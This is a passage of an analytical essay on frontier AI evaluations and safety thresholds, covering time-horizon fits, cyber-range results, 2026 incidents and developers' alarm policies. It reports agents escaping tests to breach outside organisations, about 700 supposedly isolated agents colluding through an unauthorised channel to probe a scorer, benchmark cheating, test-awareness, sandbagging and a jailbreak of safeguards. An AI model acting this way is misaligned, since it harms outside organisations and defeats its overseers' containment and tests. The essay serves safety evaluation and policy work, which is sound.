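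Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Whether that is true depends heavily on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to the two rows of OpenAI's results, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

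The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace METR finds on its benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the fit and are sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of the October requests were impossible for anyone, leaving them out would double the 80% horizon to about 33 minutes. Naam had more of OpenAI's data and made a similar adjustment, but a two-point fit is enough to show how much the 80% horizon depends on it.

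The average also combines very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. In a workload of only these two kinds, increasing monitoring's share from a fifth to half would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If researchers now delegate harder work than they did in March, the change in the average could instead understate the agents' improvement.

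Naam is right that a long benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can reliably do a researcher's job for that long. OpenAI reports that humans remain central to its research, and Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The company records are closer to real research than any benchmark, but they need a stable definition of success. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Comparing those results with November's figures for unaided work requires separating assisted from unaided successes.

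### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack, is the closest thing to real hacking that evaluators can safely run. The UK's AISI uses two. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results of ten attempts at each.

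| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It succeeded six times on the corporate network and GPT-5.5 succeeded three times, but that doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was better there, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time. The results do show that both models could connect many steps into a complete intrusion, which separate hacking puzzles can't show. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If the steps within each network were independent and equally hard, Mythos Preview's results would mean a success rate of about 98% per step on the corporate network and 84% on the industrial one.

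The ranges leave out the work of gaining initial access. AISI acknowledges that they also can't show how a model would do against defended company systems. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step, an attacker would get through the corporate network's 32 steps 19% of the time and the industrial network's seven steps 70% of the time. Multiplying these figures by Mythos Preview's success rates on the ranges gives about a 12% chance of success on the corporate network and 21% on the industrial one. The industrial attack, which looked harder in the simulation, would then be more likely to succeed. Some real networks have nobody watching them, and the ranges may be a fair guide to those.

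By the time of these results, simpler tests could show little further progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite AISI uses for its cyber time horizon. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells human and automated attack testing as an alternative to benchmarks, but AISI's results are consistent with his claim.

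### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German coding forum, and that Anthropic's models had escaped a test environment and hacked outside organisations.

The table below lists these incidents in order with the main benchmark results and threshold announcements. The first threshold announcement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and the dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The details about Anthropic come from an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026.

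| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the cyber time horizon is doubling every 8 months |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a newly launched model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution |
| February | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months |
| April | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 can complete the 32-step attack |
| April onwards | Anthropic's models breach three organisations during misconfigured tests |
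| May | AISI reports that Mythos Preview has completed both ranges |
| June | METR finds more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers the problem and temporarily shuts down a service used for training |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra after preliminary evidence of "Critical" cyber capability |
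| Early September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident at the German forum |
| October | Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon is approaching its first cyber threshold |

The range results came two to three months before the Hugging Face attack, so they gave some warning that models could carry out such attacks. They gave little or no warning of Anthropic's first breach, which may have happened before AISI reported on GPT-5.5.

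The scores were also warnings of a different event. Google's first cyber threshold, which Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes from the company's report, concerns significant help to "threat actors", meaning people who want to attack someone. In July, no such person was involved. The agents left their test and attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. For that to happen, they needed the ability to break in, a tendency to exceed their instructions, and a gap in the containment around them. As a rough calculation,

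expected incidents = runs × P(agent attempts it) × P(containment fails) × P(attack succeeds)

Suppose a developer runs an agent a million times. The agent tries to attack an outside system in one run in 1,000, containment fails for 1% of those attempts, and 60% of the attacks that get out succeed. The developer should expect six incidents. Capability benchmarks estimate only the 60% success rate. Halving that rate would still leave three expected incidents, while ten times as many runs at the original rate would raise the expected number to 60.

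The calculation wrongly treats the factors as independent. An agent that is better at hacking is also better at finding gaps in its own containment. Agents can also work together. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. A test that runs one agent at a time can't measure what such a group could do.

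METR also concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The cheating METR found in June is therefore a more relevant sign of the tendency behind the attack than any hacking score. It was evidence, a few weeks before the attack, that a very capable agent would break rules to get a better score, although cheating inside a test environment is much less serious than attacking an outside company, and one model's record doesn't establish how others will behave. If a benchmark simply marks cheating as failure, its score doesn't reflect this evidence.

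Pass-or-fail scores can hide other dangerous actions too. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. Both score zero, though only the second agent has done damage. They argue that a few confirmed cases in the logs may be enough to matter for a safety evaluation, so evaluators should focus on not missing any.

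Google now reports what its model can do separately from what it tends to do. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them, both without guardrails. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it attempted to cheat in 0.4% of cases and never succeeded, though that rate would mean 4,000 attempts in a million runs. Google also reports 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of the task. These are the company's own figures, and the 26% reduction is hard to interpret without the original rate.

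An agent that recognises it is being tested may follow the rules only for that reason. This weakens tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do, so a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety than a high hacking score is of danger. Zvi writes that Gemini 4 Argon shows much more awareness of being tested than earlier Gemini models.

### Why scores are hard to validate against incidents

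There are still too few incidents to calculate how often a warning is right, and the total depends on the counting method. The table has three incidents if each disclosure counts once and five if each affected organisation does. With a count of three, and assuming incidents occur independently, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents over a similar period. A rise to six in the next period would not show that the risk had grown, because even at a constant risk, nine incidents would split at least that unevenly between the two periods about half the time.

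Delays in reporting can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Anthropic's breaches date back to April, but the company didn't disclose them until 30 July. An analyst who compared AISI's results with public incidents in June would have found high scores and no break-ins by models under test. OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done. Developers may have had other incidents that they haven't noticed or disclosed, and outsiders can't estimate how many.

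Safeguards make the absence of harm hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests. Transformer reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. If nobody uses GPT-5.5 for a major attack, the range score would not show whether the safeguards work, the model is less effective against defended networks than on the range, or no capable attacker has tried.

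Restrictions inside a company raise the same problem. After the evidence of 7 August, OpenAI required its staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. If Astra caused no incident that month, that alone would not show whether the warning was mistaken or the restrictions worked.

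The restrictions also moved some activity to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the reduction and left the total almost unchanged. Incident counts from before and after the warning would not show this shift on their own, so developers need to report how many runs each model made and under what restrictions.

Blocked attempts could provide more data than successful break-ins, because there are likely to be many more of them. If a developer logs 200 attempts to reach outside systems in a million runs of one model and 600 in a million runs of the next, chance can't plausibly explain the increase. Both models would need the same kinds of task and the same monitoring, since a better monitor would also find more attempts. Evaluators could use these records to check whether tests of tendency predict what agents try to do, without waiting for another break-in.

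## Setting the alarm level and acting on it

Capability thresholds are usually described in words, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and no benchmark measures exactly that. Before a developer can act on benchmark results, it has to choose a score that stands in for the threshold, leave enough time to respond, and decide what to do when the evidence is unclear.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

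Failing a test can rule out a capability if any model with the capability would pass. A model that can't answer questions about common laboratory faults, even after strong elicitation, is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through a whole procedure. Passing the test proves much less, as the trial with novices showed. To show that a capability is present, a test has to closely resemble the dangerous task. Examples are a complete attack on a simulated network for hacking and a laboratory trial for biology.

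Benchmarks that are cheap to run are mostly useful for ruling capabilities out, and only while models do badly on them. Once models saturate a test, it no longer provides evidence that they are safe, but their high scores are only weak evidence that they are dangerous. Models have largely saturated written biology tests. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged this for its long-form questions about biological threats. Because models already achieve expert-level results on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anterola and colleagues treat such results as a precondition for an alarm rather than a trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 also saturated Anthropic's tests of automated AI research, after which the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers to conclude that the model could not replace a junior colleague.

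A developer in this position can write a harder test, run a trial with people, or act as if the capability were present. The last option is the quickest, and developers have used it repeatedly.

### How developers and laws use scores

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

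Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 and still the latest on the company's website in late July, added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may arise at a lower level of ability. For each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold, which can draw on expert assessments as well as scores. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

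When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the test has turned out to be too easy, but it is also the simplest way to avoid acting on an alarm. If the company published every change with its reasons, outsiders could more easily tell whether it was correcting the test or avoiding action.

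OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

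OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has reached that level or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. The company treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and EU rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

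Anthropic has moved away from fixed scores. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but does not specify which test results would show that a model had crossed them. The policy instead requires Anthropic to make a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Anthropic publishes its wider reasoning in risk reports, including the one whose account of research acceleration METR disputed. This approach lets Anthropic consider evidence that a fixed score would miss, but nobody outside the company can work out beforehand which results would change the company's conclusion.

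The wording of these thresholds is also a problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for novel weapons, taken at face value, might already cover "many models". It considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. Its policy also has no cyber threshold, because version 3.0 dropped a category that earlier versions had left undefined.

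The EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks but doesn't set a score. Article 51 allows "indicators and benchmarks" as evidence that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the criteria, along with the model's size, training data and number of users, but neither names a particular benchmark. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ training FLOPs. The largest training runs have probably passed ten times that figure, so the presumption can't distinguish between the leading models.

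American state laws instead start with the amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A score that OpenAI considers safely below its threshold could therefore still matter under those laws.

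### How early the alarm has to sound

When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it planned to test models often enough to have notice before they reached a critical level. How much notice a developer gets depends on the alarm level as well as the testing schedule. Let D be the dangerous level, d the doubling time, t the interval between tests and s the time needed to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer finds out t months later and then needs another s months, so the alarm level should be

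A = D × 2^(−(t + s)/d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, safeguards take six months to put in place, and tests run every three months. The testing interval and the safeguards together add up to a delay of nine months, or 2.25 doublings, so the alarm level has to be set at about 8.4 hours. The table shows how the alarm level changes with these assumptions.

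| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to prepare safeguards | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 8.4 hours |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 11.9 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | 16.8 hours |
| 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.8 hours |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2 months | 7.1 hours |

If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, an alarm at 8.4 hours leaves only about four and a half months before the dangerous level, and half of that time or more could pass before the next test. Preparing most of the safeguards in advance helps more than testing every month, because more frequent testing can save at most the three months between tests.

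Google DeepMind's definition of an alert threshold allows only for the time until the next assessment. With the same illustrative numbers, that would put the alarm at about 24 hours, and the six months of work on safeguards would finish too late. The company also refers to a "safety buffer" and may apply safeguards before a model reaches the critical level, but it does not say how large the buffer is.

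The formula assumes steady growth and exact measurement, but real horizons are much less certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stretched from below this alarm level to beyond the dangerous one. To protect against an estimate that is half the true value, a developer has to halve the alarm level again, to 4.2 hours. A low alarm level has the advantage that METR's suite can still measure it, since the suite becomes unreliable well before 40 hours.

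### False alarms and who pays for them

To see how many false alarms an early warning can cause, suppose that 5% of models are over the dangerous line, and that a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 45 | 5 |
| Not over the line | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about one in three, are true. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small error rate on safe models produces most of the alarms. OpenAI aims for tests with high precision (the share of alarms that are true) and high recall (the share of dangerous models caught), but its framework doesn't set a target figure for either. In this example, precision is 32% and recall is 90%.

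Precision improves as models approach the line. If 30% of models were over it, 79% of the same test's alarms would be correct. A developer with a record of false alarms from weaker models may therefore give the next alarm too little weight.

Whether an alarm with a one-in-three chance of being true justifies action depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of restricting a safe model and M the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

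p > F/(F + M)

If a miss harms society 20 times as much as a false alarm, acting makes sense at any probability above about 5%. But suppose the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delayed research, and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, M is then twice F, so it should act only above 33%. The alarm in the example has a 32% chance of being true, so the developer would ignore it even though acting would be better for society.

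False alarms also harm people outside the company. Network defenders may lose access to a tool for finding flaws, and biologists may have legitimate questions refused. Developers suffer some of the harm from a missed warning, through lawsuits and lost trust. But most of the people harmed by an attack would have had no say in the alarm level, which is a good reason not to let the developer set it alone.

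Competition also pushes alarm levels up. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what similar models already make possible. Each decision may be sensible when the danger is already public, but a careless competitor can weaken everyone's response to the same score.

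### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Weighing these costs requires an estimate of how much harm a given score implies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to produce one. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a small business, and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of an attack and the damage if it succeeds. They estimate each quantity without AI, choose benchmarks related to it, and ask experts how it would change with models of different ability. In outline,

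annual harm = attempts × P(success) × harm per success

The experts see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume that a model can reliably solve it but nothing harder. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using that model could develop a certain type of malware. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After a discussion, they revise their answers. A computer then draws values from the resulting distributions many times and combines them into a range of possible harm. The result might be a statement such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

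Much of the uncertainty comes from the experts' judgements, and multiplying their estimates can increase it. If experts give each of five steps a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 40%, they overestimate the whole attack's chance of success about threefold. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken view of AI will tend to err in the same direction at each step.

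Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their simulations probably underestimate rare, very large losses and leave out some connections between quantities, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. Weak elicitation or sandbagging would lower every benchmark score in the model, so it would understate all the risks together. Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models as substitute experts, and the estimates from two similar hacking benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Real attacks provide too little data to check the totals, so the researchers suggest publishing predictions for uplift studies before the results are known.

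### A common threshold for all developers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this approach to look for minimum thresholds that all developers could share. For hacking, they propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes AISI's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", within 100 million tokens on a fixed harness. No model released before 2026 had done so. They count two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, based on OpenAI's system card, while a later report counts three. Either count would trigger the rule, so the developer and its critics would not need to agree on the exact success rate.

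The proposal requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero, so that the alarm doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the exact interval it uses, a single success lifts the bound above zero however many attempts fail, so the rule only requires one completion. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the alarm in only 40% of ten-attempt tests, and evaluators would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering it. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, as the proposal does, matters more than the confidence bound.

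Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm. They start from a cost of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To reduce that addition to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

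The $68 billion is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the researchers chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of safeguards themselves. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI may also help defenders. Even if defenders cancelled all of that part, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that public access exceeds the $1 billion limit looks fairly stable within the model. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the cybercrime estimate. Almost any useful hacking model would exceed it, so the limit is a poor way to tell dangerous models from ordinary ones. The limit also comes from a law about single incidents, while the $68 billion adds up a year of mostly small ones.

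They could not set a comparable threshold for biology. No existing test is unsaturated, widely validated and able to cover the whole path from planning to release. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to check the estimated probabilities against past attempts. Gains at the planning stage may matter little if a novice still can't obtain or prepare the material. The proposed alarm would therefore require evidence of uplift at the physical and practical stages, but nobody has yet estimated that uplift in a form that developers could share.

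One proposed threshold for automated AI research is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This resembles one of OpenAI's criteria for Critical self-improvement. METR's estimate of about a twofold speedup at Anthropic is well below the proposed threshold. An alarm set at this level would come late, because three months at that pace would already have produced 15 months' worth of ordinary progress.

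### What alarms have led to

When the evidence has been unclear, developers have mostly assumed that the capability is present. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it provisionally treated the model as if it had. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level. It later treated GPT-5 as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. These classifications remain defensible because the later results from the laboratory trial could not exclude a modest uplift.

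A developer may have no obligation to act on a benchmark result if its policy sets no threshold for that capability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, completed the same simulated cyberattack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require the company to respond.

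The clearest example of an alarm interrupting work came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its written reasoning in every agentic use, including training.

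The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. This may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. If so, the framework does not require a halt while a Critical capability is suspected but unconfirmed. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. AFP reported that the rollout to selected customers began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the alarm.

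OpenAI first classified a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February, six months before the announcement about Astra. The company had about as much time as the illustrative calculation allows for safeguards if that classification prompted it to start preparing for Critical models, but only weeks if it waited for the August results.

A developer can also hold back a model because of how it behaves, which capability scores don't measure. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

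### Who sets and reads the alarm

In all these cases, the developer chose the threshold, interpreted the results and decided on the response. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, under the oversight of a board committee. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it says so little about the tests or the level of assurance required. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

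Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. They know their models best, and binding themselves to a fixed score would be a mistake if a third of the test's items were faulty or the model had cheated. OpenAI's announcement about Astra also shows that a company will sometimes raise an alarm despite the delay and expense. But outsiders see only the alarms a company announces, so they can't count the times a model came close to a threshold and the company decided the test was wrong.

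Developers could keep their discretion and still let others check how they use it. Before testing, they could publish the alarm score, the harness, the number of attempts and the response they plan. If they later set the result aside, they would have to explain why. An independent institute could run the test and publish the result when it informs the company. Anterola and colleagues consider their hacking threshold already verifiable in this way but not enforceable, because no public body has the power to compel the necessary audits and impose consequences across companies. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that sets a high alarm level, or none, is less likely to be penalised.
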